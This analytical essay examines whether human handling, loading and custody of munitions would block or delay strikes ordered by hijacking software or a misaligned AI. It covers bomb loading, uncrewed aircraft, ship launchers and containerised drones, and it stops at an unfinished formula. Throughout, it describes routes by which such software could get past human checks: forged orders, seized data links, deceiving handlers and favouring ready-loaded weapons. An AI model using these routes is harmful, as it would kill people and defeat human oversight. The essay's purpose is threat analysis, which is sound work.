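# Human handling, loading and custody of munitions as a barrier to strikes directed by software

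## The steps between storage and a strike, and the argument that people guard them

Munitions handling is the work of taking bombs, missiles, shells and warheads out of storage, assembling them, moving them to the aircraft, launcher or gun that will fire them, loading them and arming them. In most armed forces, people do most of this work with lifting gear and hand tools, under strict rules about who may hold a weapon and who must sign for it. Some nuclear-armed states also keep warheads with a separate organisation until an order is given to release them. Machines now do some of the work, for instance in tank turrets and ships' magazines, and engineers are building robots to do more.

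Munitions handling matters to AI risk because software that had taken control of a military command system could send out an order to attack, but somebody would still have to fetch the bombs. An attack is a software-directed strike when its target, timing and order come from software, whether or not a legitimate commander is behind it. The troubling case is a strike with no such commander, where the software might be an intruder's program or a misaligned AI, which is a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. How far handlers would stop or slow such a strike depends on the weapon, on what the handlers know, and on how much of their work a machine now does.

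### Choosing targets and hitting them

In the war that the United States began against Iran in February 2026, American forces could choose targets much faster than they hit them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. According to the official, computer vision raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and the number rose to 5,000 once they had Claude, Anthropic's large language model, inside Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 342 a day, roughly a fifteenth of the higher processing rate.

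The comparison needs care because the 5,000 is one official's figure, reported secondhand, and describes a pace of work rather than a log of targets approved for attack in Iran. An outsider cannot tell how many of the "processed" targets a commander would have wanted to hit. The count of strikes is firmer, since it matches the total for 6 April in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command that ran the campaign.

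The pace of US strikes slowed over time. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. By 28 March, the 29th day, CENTCOM had counted more than 11,000, an average of about 379 a day. The next nine days added some 2,000, or about 222 a day. The daily rates are rough because the totals are rounded, but the slowdown is clear. Slow target processing is a poor explanation for it, since the US still had Maven at its disposal.

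Handling is only one of the other possible limits on the pace of strikes. Aircraft are scarce. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted 62 bomber sorties in the campaign, fewer than two a day, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*, a news agency report of 8 April. Every aircraft must return, refuel and rearm before it can strike again. Stocks of guided munitions are finite, and commanders may hold some back for another war. People also decide what is worth hitting, and the list of fixed targets gets shorter as a campaign goes on. By Caine's count, more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were targets that emerged during the fighting. The published totals don't show how much the work of building and loading bombs limits the pace. They do support a weaker claim, which Steckler also suggests, that targeting may be easier to automate than the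 rest of what a military does.

### One guided bomb, from store to release

To illustrate the rest of the work, suppose a US Air Force fighter flying from a base on land is to drop a bomb fitted with a Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM). This common American kit makes an unguided bomb steer itself to a set of coordinates.

A bomb's explosive-filled steel body, fuze and guidance kit are usually kept in separate stores, in a guarded area some distance from the runway. A munitions controller receives the day's requirement, which follows from the flying schedule, and a munitions crew collects the parts and records what it has taken. The crew then assembles the bomb, fitting the fuze and bolting on the tail section that holds the guidance unit and moving fins.

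Drivers tow the finished bomb to the flight line on a trailer. A separate load crew then raises it to a rack under the wing or inside the weapons bay, locks it in place and makes the connections between bomb and aircraft. "Loading" refers only to this step, attaching a munition to the aircraft, launcher or gun that will fire it. The pilot usually inspects the weapon before climbing in. Ground crew pull the remaining safety pins, often close to the runway and shortly before take-off.

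In the air, the pilot or a weapons officer confirms the target data, sets the cockpit switches that permit a release, and drops the bomb. As the bomb falls, a wire or lanyard that stays with the aircraft starts the fuze, which becomes ready to detonate once the bomb is at a safe distance. Arming, which means removing or changing the safety devices that keep a munition from firing or exploding, happens in several stages. People carry out the early stages on the ground and in the cockpit, and the fuze completes the last one after release.

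Storing, assembling, moving, loading and arming a bomb together make up the handling chain. Four or five groups of people handle or control the bomb before it falls, and most of them never leave the ground. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft removes only one of those groups. The MQ-9, a large American attack drone, has nobody on board, but crews still assemble its bombs and hang them under its wings. The steps are much the same on an aircraft carrier, except that bombs travel by lift from the magazine to the flight deck instead of being towed across an airfield.

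Other weapons need fewer steps at the moment of use because crews completed the rest earlier. A missile may stand in its launcher for months, and such a ready-loaded weapon needs no further handling before someone, or something, fires it. Some nuclear weapons, by contrast, need an extra step that conventional bombs do not. This step, called mating, joins a warhead to the missile or aircraft that delivers it. A warhead stored separately is unmated.

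### What handlers supply

Custody is responsibility for possessing, guarding, moving and accounting for a weapon. Armed forces normally separate it from the authority to order the weapon's use and give the two to different people. For example, the sergeant who signs for a bomb cannot decide to drop it, and the general who can order the attack may never have been inside the store. Software that forged an order, or seized the channel through which orders travel, would gain the appearance of authority but not custody, which would stay with the people who held the keys to the store.

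Handlers contribute labour, possession and judgement. Labour is the most visible, since the bomb stays in pieces unless people lift, drive, fit and connect its parts. A crew that physically holds a weapon can also prevent its use by doing nothing, and anyone who wants it has to get it from them. Handlers may also exercise judgement, because a person who receives an order can question whether it is genuine, call someone to check, or refuse.

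Labour and possession are easy to confuse because the same person often supplies both, but machines can take over the labour alone. An autoloader, a mechanism inside a gun or vehicle that moves rounds from its own magazine into the barrel, replaces a human loader's labour. So does an automated magazine, a store built into a ship, vehicle or launcher that selects and delivers munitions by machine. Robots can also move munitions from the store to the weapon. Using these machines does not necessarily mean that people have given up possession. A robot could lift every bomb on a base while a sergeant still held the key to the store, and a navy could put a fully mechanical magazine behind a switch that only an officer may close. How much protection survives automation depends on whether armed forces keep such a person in place after the labour that justified the post has gone.

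Conversely, a crew can continue to handle and hold the weapons while exercising very little judgement, if it receives only a list of weapons and a time. The number of people in a handling chain therefore indicates how much work an attack requires, but not how many chances there are for someone to object.

### The argument in five premises

The case that human handling is a barrier to illegitimate software-directed strikes can be laid out as follows.

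1. The weapon is not already loaded.
2. The steps that remain before it can be used need people.
3. Those people can tell an illegitimate order from a proper one.
4. They would refuse the illegitimate order, and nobody could replace them in time.
5. The delay that results is long enough to matter.

If the first premise is false for some weapon, its handlers have already done their part and the other premises don't matter for that weapon. The second premise concerns labour and possession, and autoloaders and robots weaken it. The third and fourth concern judgement. The fifth concerns conditions outside the store. An hour's delay matters if a legitimate commander can discover the false order and cancel it in that time, but much less if the software has cut off everyone who could.

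A weaker version of the argument leaves out the third and fourth premises and claims only that people delay a strike. Even handlers who suspect nothing and follow the on-screen instructions exactly need time to build and load bombs, and in that time somebody else may notice that something is wrong. The stronger version, that people stop the strike, needs all five premises. The two are worth keeping separate because evidence that handlers would obey a forged order would refute only the stronger one.

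Either version of the argument may hold for some weapons and not others, such as for a bomb in a store but not for a missile in a launcher a few miles away. On balance this weakens the barrier, because software in control of a command system could choose the weapons that needed the least human involvement.

### Who has argued for it, and who against

Writers on AI risk have mostly addressed this question in passing. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, come close to stating the second premise. They write that even if humans lost control of an autonomous weapon, it would still depend on fuel, ammunition and maintenance, which would limit the damage it could do before they ran out. They compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident. They add that states can safeguard strategic weapons with physical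 controls and human overrides.

Dubber and Lazar want to direct attention to cyberattack, where the constraint disappears because a program can copy itself and strike again without munitions. The barrier argument therefore applies only to physical weapons, since the people who handle munitions cannot stop a cyberattack on a power grid. Their reasoning also starts from a single platform that has already set out. Supply limits how long that platform can keep fighting, but doesn't prevent it from using the weapons it left with. Software inside a command system could direct many platforms and the units that resupply them, and the comparison with an industrial accident would then look much too mild.

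Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, make another argument from supply. They doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons could soon kill more than a million people, their threshold for a global catastrophe, partly because industry could not build enough of them. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world's militaries would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. That forecast is out of date, as Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned systems a year, as Steckler reports, most of them small drones that a pilot flies by video link. But their point that giving each drone more firepower would only make ordnance the bottleneck still holds, because each attack drone needs a warhead that somebody has made, moved and attached.

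The main source on conscience, as opposed to supply, is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to take over a state. It treats people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history, which is close to the fourth premise. It also argues that this check may not last. A leader with fully autonomous forces would no longer need soldiers to agree, and would not have to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups. Forethought judged in April 2025 that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking them to enable a coup. Sixteen months later, Steckler found that unmanned systems in the war in Ukraine still needed at least one human pilot each, and often a crew.

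*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about weapons in general, arguing that a human operator can control only one drone, decides at human speed and may refuse an unethical order, and that AI removes all of these limits. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario, without claiming how likely it is, in which millions of drones have replaced soldiers as the basic units of the military and AI systems have nearly all the control. The scenario concerns who commands and who fights. Machines would also have to take over the rearming to remove the handling barrier.

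War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, published an argument in 2024 that totalitarian regimes have a particular reason to pursue military AI, since it makes them less dependent on soldiers who might turn on them. Such a regime would see a handler's power to refuse as a defect. By contrast, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that in arms control each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. It also asks whether military AI systems can leave room for human disobedience at all.

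Software could also get past the handlers by deceiving them, without using force or robots. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, lists four requirements for an AI to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt the goal, gain control of key physical systems such as the means of launching nuclear weapons, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without human support afterwards. A single strike would require far less than extinction, and an attacker with fewer targets would not have to meet the last requirement, but it would still have to persuade people. Handlers who believed they were serving their own government would supply the labour and hand over the weapon willingly. The third premise would then fail even though nobody had been asked to do anything they thought was wrong.

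## Loading and arming aircraft by hand

The US Air Force still builds, loads and arms its bombs largely by hand. The second premise, that the remaining steps need people, is therefore well supported on airfields. But the job takes fewer people than one might expect, and crews can finish much of it before any order to attack.

### Building the bomb

Crews usually assemble American guided bombs from separate parts. In Air Force Times' *How to build the Mr. Potato Bomb for the B-2* (2019), a sergeant at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri compares the bomb to a Mr. Potato Head toy because one bomb body takes many different noses, tails and fins. For example, a crew turns a 500-pound Mark 82 body into a GBU-12 laser-guided bomb by adding a set of fins and a computer control group, according to a US budget document for fiscal 2019 reproduced by the defence database DACIS.

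According to Air Force Global Strike Command's *The key to destruction*, the flight-line squadrons at Whiteman send the munitions squadron a forecast of what they will need for missions or training, and the builders assemble bombs to match. The builders once assembled 248 Mark 82s in three days, with a best day of 108 or 109. An experienced technician inspects the finished bombs, mainly to check that the tail kits work and that everything is secure. After that, only the shop that delivers the bombs to the flight line handles them before the loaders do, and its staff do not need to know what a correctly built bomb looks like. A U.S. Navy training manual is stricter about assembly, requiring a crew leader and a quality and safety observer in every assembly crew, however well trained the other members are.

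All of these checks concern whether the bomb will work and whether it might hurt someone on the base. The builders can learn almost nothing about the target from a list of bomb types and quantities, so they have little basis for objecting to it.

It is harder to say how long building the bombs would delay a strike. A retired colonel told Air Force Times that builders typically get 24 to 48 hours' notice of the munitions they will work on. Before Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, maintainers at Whiteman had nearly a week to build and load the GBU-57s, the largest American bunker-busting bombs, and to refuel and inspect the bombers, according to the 131st Bomb Wing's *SecAF, CSAF visit Whiteman AFB following Operation Midnight Hammer*. In both cases, people may have had much more time than they needed. The 248 Mark 82s work out at about 83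 a day, enough for dozens of fighter sorties. Building therefore adds hours to a strike that starts with unassembled bombs, but it may add no time if the base already has assembled ones.

### The load crew

Airmen call the people who put bombs together "ammo" and the people who put them on aircraft "weapons", according to Task & Purpose's *How airmen perform the fine art of arming F-16 fighter jets with* (2022). Weapons airmen work in small fixed crews. The manual that governs them, the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Armament Systems Management* (2025), sets the load crew at three people for an F-16 or F-35 fighter and four for a B-1, B-2 or B-52 bomber.

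A fighter's loading crew has three members. The crew chief runs the operation, the second member prepares the aircraft and loads the weapon, and the third prepares the munition and drives the bomb lift truck, which airmen call a jammer. Loading crews for bombers have a fourth member to drive the truck. The jammer works something like a forklift, and crews need it because the bombs commonly weigh between 500 and 2,000 pounds and have to be lined up very precisely with the rack.

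Safety rules require a crew chief to keep the number of people near the explosives to a minimum. One of the Whiteman builders describes the principle as the fewest people around the fewest munitions for the shortest time. This makes sense as protection against an accidental explosion, but it also means that few people see any particular weapon go onto an aircraft and have a chance to notice something wrong.

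A weapons expediter manages loading across the flight line and must stay there while crews load munitions, making sure that only certified people do it. The expediter also coordinates deliveries with the munitions controllers and inspects at least a quarter of the conventionally loaded aircraft due to fly. A daily log records the aircraft, crew, task and times, and a second form tracks which munitions each aircraft carries and expends. A crew chief normally supervises only one aircraft at a time. During loading, nobody outside the crew may enter the cockpit or switch on the aircraft's power without the chief's approval.

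The paperwork would help an investigator establish who loaded which weapon on which jet. It could also show that a weapon did not match the flying schedule, although such checks have failed badly, as when airmen at Minot Air Force Base mistakenly loaded nuclear-armed missiles onto a B-52 in 2007. The log's required fields do not include a target. If the schedule itself were false, an aircraft loaded to match it could pass every check.

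The manual also bears on the fourth premise, that nobody could replace handlers who refused, because strangers could not take over without first being certified. Loaders certify in a particular crew position and on particular munitions, and most must load each of those munitions at least once every 90 days to stay certified. More than three technical errors in an evaluation normally means a fail. Colbert reports in *28th AMXS weapons crew ready to lock and load* that new arrivals on the B-1 at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota go through about two weeks of walkthroughs for their first certification.

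If one crew refused to load an aircraft, another crew on the same base could do it. Colbert describes a squadron that works around the clock in three shifts, so a refusal might delay the aircraft only until the next shift came on. The manual also allows uncertified people to load live conventional munitions if two certifying officials supervise them directly and the maintenance group commander approves. Replacing loaders would be slow only if most of the loaders on a base refused together, which would require them to share their suspicions.

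### How long loading takes

The Air Force keeps its official loading times on an internal site, and its manual warns units against using them to predict how fast a base can prepare aircraft for combat. The times come from crews working under controlled conditions. Published accounts of exercises are less precise but more relevant to combat preparation.

Published accounts differ on how long it normally takes to refuel and rearm an F-35. Abordo (2025), in *F-35 Hot Turns*, puts it at about three hours with the engine off. A test team in Nevada took less than half that time with a hot integrated combat turn, in which crews refuel and rearm the aircraft simultaneously with the engine running. Staheli (2025), in *419th Fighter Wing certifies Air Force Reserve's first F-35 hot integrated combat*, reports that a reserve wing in Utah aimed to cut the time from over an hour to under 25 minutes. Air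 & Space Forces Magazine's *Maintainers Reload and Refuel a 'Hot' F-35A for the First Time* gives both the three-hour baseline and the 25-minute goal. The difference in baselines may come from the weapons involved or from how much servicing each unit counted, but none of the three accounts explains it.

If a base flies 24 F-35 sorties in a day and a three-person load crew is present for the whole of each turn, the labour required depends heavily on which estimate of turn time is correct.

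| Time for each turn | Crew-hours for 24 sorties | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 72 | 216 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 72 |
| 25 minutes | 10 | 30 |

The top row probably overstates the loaders' share, because some of the three hours is spent on fuelling and servicing. The table leaves out the builders, drivers, fuellers and supervisors. If each aircraft carried two bombs, the day would require 48. That is a little over half a day's output at Whiteman's average rate for Mark 82s, though guided bombs may take longer.

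At three hours a turn, the base would need at least six three-person crews working 12-hour shifts, or 18 people. At 25 minutes, a single crew could in theory do all the loading in ten hours if the aircraft arrived one after another. No base would plan on that, and the fast turns take practice (one loader in Utah said her team had rehearsed for a week, about eight hours a day). Still, a day of air strikes requires few loaders, so an attacker who had to persuade or deceive them would need to do so with only a small number of people, and for less time as the turns got shorter.

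Bombers take longer to load. Colbert reports that Ellsworth's loaders spend up to ten hours at a time loading munitions. Crews can shorten the wait by filling the B-1's rotary launcher, a revolving frame that holds eight missiles, before bringing it to the aircraft. The Aviationist's *Munitions Airmen Show Everything That Goes Into The Loading Of The B-1B's* (2023) describes a crew doing this with dummy cruise missiles. The crew inspects a missile, lifts it with the jammer, lines it up under the launcher, connects it to an ejector rack and runs a series of checks, then repeats the process for the other seven. Preloading saves 19 hours of load time per aircraft, which implies that loading a B-1 one weapon at a time can take most of a day.

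The technique dates from the B-1's early years, and the Air Force revived it at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas after three decades of disuse. *7th Munitions Squadron sharpens their edge* (Schellenberg, 2026) records airmen there preparing cruise missiles on the loading frames in February 2026. One advantage is that crews can work under a roof, out of sight of satellites. Much of the work remains, but crews do it before the order instead of after, so it no longer delays the strike. They may have finished days before anyone issued a false order.

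Other changes cut the time on the flight line itself. Two crews can load one bomber at once, which the Air Force manual calls the primary method for loading bombers quickly. According to a photo caption by Tran (2025), two crews loaded a B-1 this way at Dyess in September 2025. The manual forbids refuelling at the same time because a bomber settles on its wheels as it takes on fuel. For the B-52, Cyber Innovation Center's *AFGSC tests munition loader defense tech to upgrade B-52 operations* describes a kit costing under $1,000 that could save about 25 minutes per loading effort. None of these measures needs a robot, although engineers are also working on robotic loaders. The fifth premise, that the delay is long enough to matter, therefore depends on how ready a base is. A legitimate commander might have a day to discover a false order if the base starts with bomb parts and an empty B-1,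 but the time could be under half an hour for an F-35 with assembled bombs beside it.

### Safety pins and fuzes

A bomb loaded on an aircraft is not ready to use until a small arming crew pulls its safety pins near the runway. The pins block the release rack, the fuze or both. Crews wait until the aircraft is near the runway because an accidental release there would endanger fewer people. If a pin stayed in, the bomb would remain on the aircraft or fall without exploding, depending on which pin it was.

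The Air Force manual treats these last checks as a separate task, which crews perform "immediately prior to launch". It lets qualified people from any aircraft maintenance or munitions trade help someone trained to run the checklist, so more people on a base can do this job than can load a live bomb.

The safety pins are valuable as a human check because they are removed so late. By then the order has arrived and the aircraft is ready to go, but a few people can still keep its weapons from working by leaving the pins in. They might pull the pins anyway, because they see a scheduled aircraft with the expected load and a pilot waiting to leave, and they are trained to get it away safely and on time.

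After take-off, the aircraft takes over most of the physical work. It holds the weapon, passes it target data and, on the command to release, fires small explosive cartridges to push it clear. Without this push, a bomb might stay close, because fast-moving air creates low pressure under the aircraft.

A fuze generally keeps the explosive train, the sequence of charges that sets off the main explosive, interrupted until it senses physical signs of a real launch. For a bomb, these might be the pull of the lanyard followed by either airflow or the passage of a set time. A missile's fuze can sense the acceleration of its motor. The Air Force weapons manual *T.O. 1-1M-34* covers the minimum safe fuze arming time that mission planners use.

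A fuze of this kind protects the crew and the people at the base, but it does not prevent a software-directed strike, because the bomb falls the same way whether the order was genuine or forged. In a conventional air strike, people do almost all the physical work until they remove the pins, and the aircraft and the weapon do almost all of it afterwards. The main task left for a person is deciding whether to release the bomb, and in a crewed aircraft that person is on board.

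### Aircraft without a pilot on board

Taking the pilot out of the aircraft does not shrink the load crew. Under the U.S. Air Force manual, the MQ-9 has three loaders, the same number as an F-16, with the same division of tasks. The drone also has a pilot and a sensor operator in a control station that may be on another continent.

The newer Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, are a harder test because the Air Force intends them to do more on their own. The first two types are Anduril's YFQ-44A and the YFQ-42A from General Atomics, maker of the MQ-9. In February 2026 the Air Force disclosed that the YFQ-44A was flying with inert missiles under its wings (FlightGlobal, 2026). According to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*, the flights were meant to check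 the aircraft's structure, aerodynamics and fit with the weapon before any live use.

The programme has moved quickly since then. Both companies received production contracts in June. In July the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in what it called a live-fire test, but a spokesperson said that the missile was inert and the target digital (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). In late November the YFQ-42A fired its first missile, also an AIM-120, from an internal weapons bay (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons*). That target was also digital (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*).

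The launches show that both aircraft can release a missile in flight. They are weak evidence about handling, because a test team, unlike a squadron at war, can take as long as it likes to prepare one missile. The manual does not yet list load crews for either aircraft. Someone still has to move an AIM-120 from a store to a wing or weapons bay, and removing the cockpit does not make that easier. FlightGlobal notes that fitting weapons to the two aircraft may look quite different, since one carries them externally and the other internally.

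CCA do change what happens between the decision to fire and the launch. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the U.S. Air Force promises that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. In the same release, General Dale White, who manages the programme, describes an aircraft that can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits a pilot has set. The two statements are compatible because a person still gives permission before software performs the steps that someone in the cockpit used to perform by hand.

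But the permission then travels over a data link, which hostile software might seize. In a crewed fighter, that software would still have to get past the pilot, but in a CCA there might be no one to stop it after take-off. The ground crew who loaded and armed the missile would be the last people near it. Removing the pilot therefore leaves most of the labour in place but makes the handlers' judgement more important, even though they have much less information than the pilot had.

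### Small drones

Small attack drones need only a few soldiers to handle their munitions. In Ukrainian teams flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, one soldier commonly flies while another prepares the munition, attaches it to the drone and arms it shortly before launch. Roles vary between units, and in a small team one person may do several jobs. Storing, assembling, loading and arming, which an air base divides among separate shops, can all happen in one shelter.

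These handlers are better placed than the bomb builders at Whiteman to learn what the target is, because the person fitting the warhead may be sitting beside the pilot, able to see the video and ask. Having to fit so many warheads would still slow a very large attack, unless teams had already prepared them. The delay for a single drone is slight, since a small munition needs no lift truck and takes very little time to attach.

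The US Army wants to make munitions easier to attach to drones. Its Armaments Center is working with manufacturers on modular connections between drones and conventional munitions, including the Picatinny Common Lethality Interface Kit, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. A standard connection is meant to let the Army change a drone, sensor or munition without redesigning the others. At least one commercial munition, Bravo Ordnance's HitchHiker, already complies with the kit. The Army had not chosen a single standard by September 2026, when companies at an Army webinar were still asking when it would do so and whether safety reviews would follow common criteria.

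With a common connector, a person would still have to plug the munition in, but that person would be easier to replace, because fitting a warhead would take less skill and the same training would serve for many drones. That weakens the fourth premise a little. If the standard also passed arming commands from the drone to the munition, software could take over a step that a soldier now performs by hand. The Army's briefings did cover fuze safety, and Colonel Isaac Cuthbertson, who manages the Army's close combat systems, told the companies that adding safety at the end of the engineering process was too slow for the pace the Army now wants. A uniform connector would also be much easier for a machine to handle than an improvised mount, so a standard meant to help soldiers could later help automate their part of the job.

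## Weapons that stand loaded, and what happens when they run out

A Ukrainian drone team may attach a warhead minutes before take-off, but a warship can carry loaded missiles for months. The people who handled those missiles finished their work before the ship left port, possibly before anyone had thought of the target. The barrier argument's first premise, that the weapon is not already loaded, is false for such weapons, so handlers cannot stop the first salvo by refusing to work. Once the launchers are empty, handlers are needed to reload them, which for some weapons gives them a great deal of influence over how long an attack can last.

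### Missiles in sealed canisters

Armed forces keep a weapon loaded when they expect to need it before anyone could load it. A ship's crew may have only a minute or two to respond to an incoming missile, too little time to fetch an interceptor from storage. Some nuclear missiles stand ready in silos and submarines for a similar reason.

Modern missiles are packaged so that they can stay ready to fire for long periods. Manufacturers typically seal each missile in a canister that serves as shipping crate, storage box and launch tube. The canister keeps out salt and damp, and solid rocket fuel lasts for years, so nobody has to open it on board. On American cruisers and destroyers, the canisters stand upright in the Mark 41 vertical launching system, a block of cells beneath the deck with a hatch over each cell. Once a crew has lowered a canister into its cell and wired it to the ship, the missile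 needs only electrical commands to launch.

An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer, the US Navy's main surface warship, has up to 96 of these cells, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Holds First TRAM At-Sea VLS Loading Test* (2024). The Navy fills them with a mix of Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can hit targets ashore, and interceptors for shooting down aircraft and other missiles, so not every cell is available for attacks on land. The Navy does not publish the mix for a given ship. One of the smaller interceptors fits four to a cell, so a destroyer can carry more than 96 missiles.

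The handlers' work ends when the ship sails, but the crew still has custody of the missiles. Some of a destroyer's roughly 300 sailors work at the consoles that launch the Tomahawks, and they could refuse a launch order or question an unexpected one. They are more like pilots than bomb builders, since they act when the weapon is used and may know something about the target. They have less opportunity to object in air defence, because Aegis, the ship's combat system, has a mode that the crew can switch on to let it fire on incoming threats without a separate human command for each one.

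Air-defence batteries on land also stand loaded. A launcher for the American Patriot system carries up to 16 of its smaller interceptors in sealed canisters, and soldiers replace the spent ones with a crane. The U.S. Army's *Army Air Defenders assess IonStrike interceptors to support Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* describes IonStrike, a newer interceptor that launches from a pallet on a cue from radars. The launcher in the tests held four interceptors. An air-defence brigade is working with the manufacturer, DZYNE, on one that holds 12, which would triple the number that could launch before anyone had to reload.

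An IonStrike operator can call off an interceptor after launch if, for example, the target turns out to be friendly. To do so, the operator would need accurate information about the target, which comes from the same radars and command system that cued the launch. Interceptors are poorly suited to attacking a city, but a false order to an air-defence battery could still bring down an airliner.

### Drones in containers

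Ready-loaded weapons can be disguised as ordinary cargo. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases in an operation it called Spider's Web. Dir.bg's *Армията на САЩ показа как може да изстрелва рояци от дронове* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, describes attack drones hidden in a cargo container and carried into the Russian interior, thousands of kilometres from the front, for one of the largest attacks on Russia's air force. The SBU released photographs of small drones packed beneath the roofs of wooden cabins. Trucks took the cabins to places near the bases, the roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew out.

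People did all the loading. SBU personnel prepared the drones and packed them into the cabins before the trucks set off. Drivers then transported the cabins, and Russian news outlets reported that some of the drivers thought they were delivering prefabricated houses. People also flew the drones. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the operation used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators.

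Spider's Web shows how far apart the handling of weapons and the strike can be. Once the trucks were in place, nobody had to be near the drones, and the last person on the scene who could have kept them on the ground was a driver who may not have known they were there. The attack had a legitimate commander and human pilots, so it is not evidence that software could plan or run one. A software-directed strike built the same way would still need people to fill the trucks, but it would need their cooperation only in advance. If they learned the truth afterwards, they could no longer withhold the weapons, so they would have to warn somebody.

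Defence companies now offer the same arrangement as a standard product. TechRadar's *German defense giant tests moving truck launcher carrying 18 kamikaze drones* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the German manufacturer Rheinmetall launched one of its FV-014 drones from a moving truck. The FV-014 is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle while it looks for a target and then dives into it. The company claims that a launcher the size of a 20-foot shipping container can hold up to 18 of them, each with a warhead of about 6 kilograms, but the trial is evidence only that a truck can launch the drone while moving. All 18 warheads together would weigh about 108 kilograms, less than half as much as one 500-pound bomb, so the container would be a weak weapon against a large building, though it would be dangerous to 18 parked aircraft.

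American agencies want similar launchers. TWZ's *Drone Swarms Packed Into Unassuming Containers Sought By DARPA* reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent a request to industry after the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, had made a very similar one. The US Army has assessed a containerised drone launcher under both remote and autonomous control, according to *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge* from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

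Electric drones slowly lose battery charge, so a launch container that had to stand ready for months would need a power supply or regular visits. Anyone making those visits would be a handler who might notice that something was wrong, although a technician checking batteries has no particular reason to ask what the drones are for.

### Launchers without a crew

A container still needs something to carry it, but the US Army is developing launchers that can move without a driver, so another group of people would no longer need to be present.

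On 12 November 2026 the US Army demonstrated a small drone launcher at its Grafenwoehr training area in Bavaria. *Американський наземний робот запустив рій із 18 дронів-камікадзе*, a report by the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua that cites the Army's development command and *Stars and Stripes*, describes the sequence. A cargo drone dropped a smoke charge near the practice target. A R3NEGADE, a tracked or wheeled robot that had come out of a shipping container, then released 18 attack drones one after another from a launcher on its back, and they carried out what the Army called an autonomous attack.

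It is hard to tell how much the software decided. TV Azteca's *Drones kamikaze* (2026) reports that no soldier operated the drones from beside the vehicle, but one may have done so from farther away. According to 24tv.ua, the Army did not disclose how the operator and the software divided the work. "Autonomous" could mean that software assigned the targets, or only that it flew the drones to a point that a soldier had chosen. People plainly controlled other weapons in the demonstration. Soldiers from the 173rd Airborne Brigade struck a target with a drone that its pilot steered by camera, and a second R3NEGADE carried a Javelin anti-tank missile on a remotely controlled mount. Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, describes the whole event as part of the Army's evaluation of options for future formations, so the drone system is still some way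 from entering service.

Soldiers or contractors presumably loaded the 18 drones by hand beforehand. The robot's job was to deliver and launch them, not to refill the launcher. The Army is interested in keeping people away from the launch site. According to 24tv.ua, units could store loaded robots in containers at chosen positions and bring them into action quickly, with fewer soldiers nearby.

A store of that kind would separate handlers from the strike more completely than a destroyer does. A ship's crew live among their missiles and would notice a launch at once, whereas a robot in a container might have only a guard nearby. The guard would have custody of the weapon, but could stop a strike only by knowing what was inside and acting before the robot drove out. Whether that custody was still a barrier would depend mostly on ordinary arrangements, such as whether the container needed a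 person with a key to open it.

The Army's driverless missile launcher, the Common Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher (CAML), is a larger project and further from completion. It is meant to combine a self-driving vehicle with interchangeable pallets of munitions. According to the U.S. Army's *Army selects Georgia Tech Research Institute as Weapon Systems Integrator* (2026), the institute received an award worth up to $33.4 million, announced on 21 August, to make the separately built parts work together. The work should take about 36 months, until the second half of 2029. The Army had not yet awarded the contract for the vehicle itself. It calls CAML a prototype demonstration and says it has made no decision to produce the launcher. Soldiers fired an earlier version in June 2025.

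The Army did not say in its announcement who would load the pallets. Rockets for HIMARS, an existing American launcher, come in sealed pods of six. Its crew of three drives to a resupply point and uses the vehicle's crane to swap an empty pod for a full one. If an uncrewed launcher came to the same place, a person there or a machine would have to do the crew's share of the work. A person loading it would have no crew to ask what the launcher had been firing at.

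### The first salvo and the second

A simple formula separates the work that handlers have finished from the work they have yet to do:

strikes possible by time *t* = ready-loaded weapons + (reload rate × working time)

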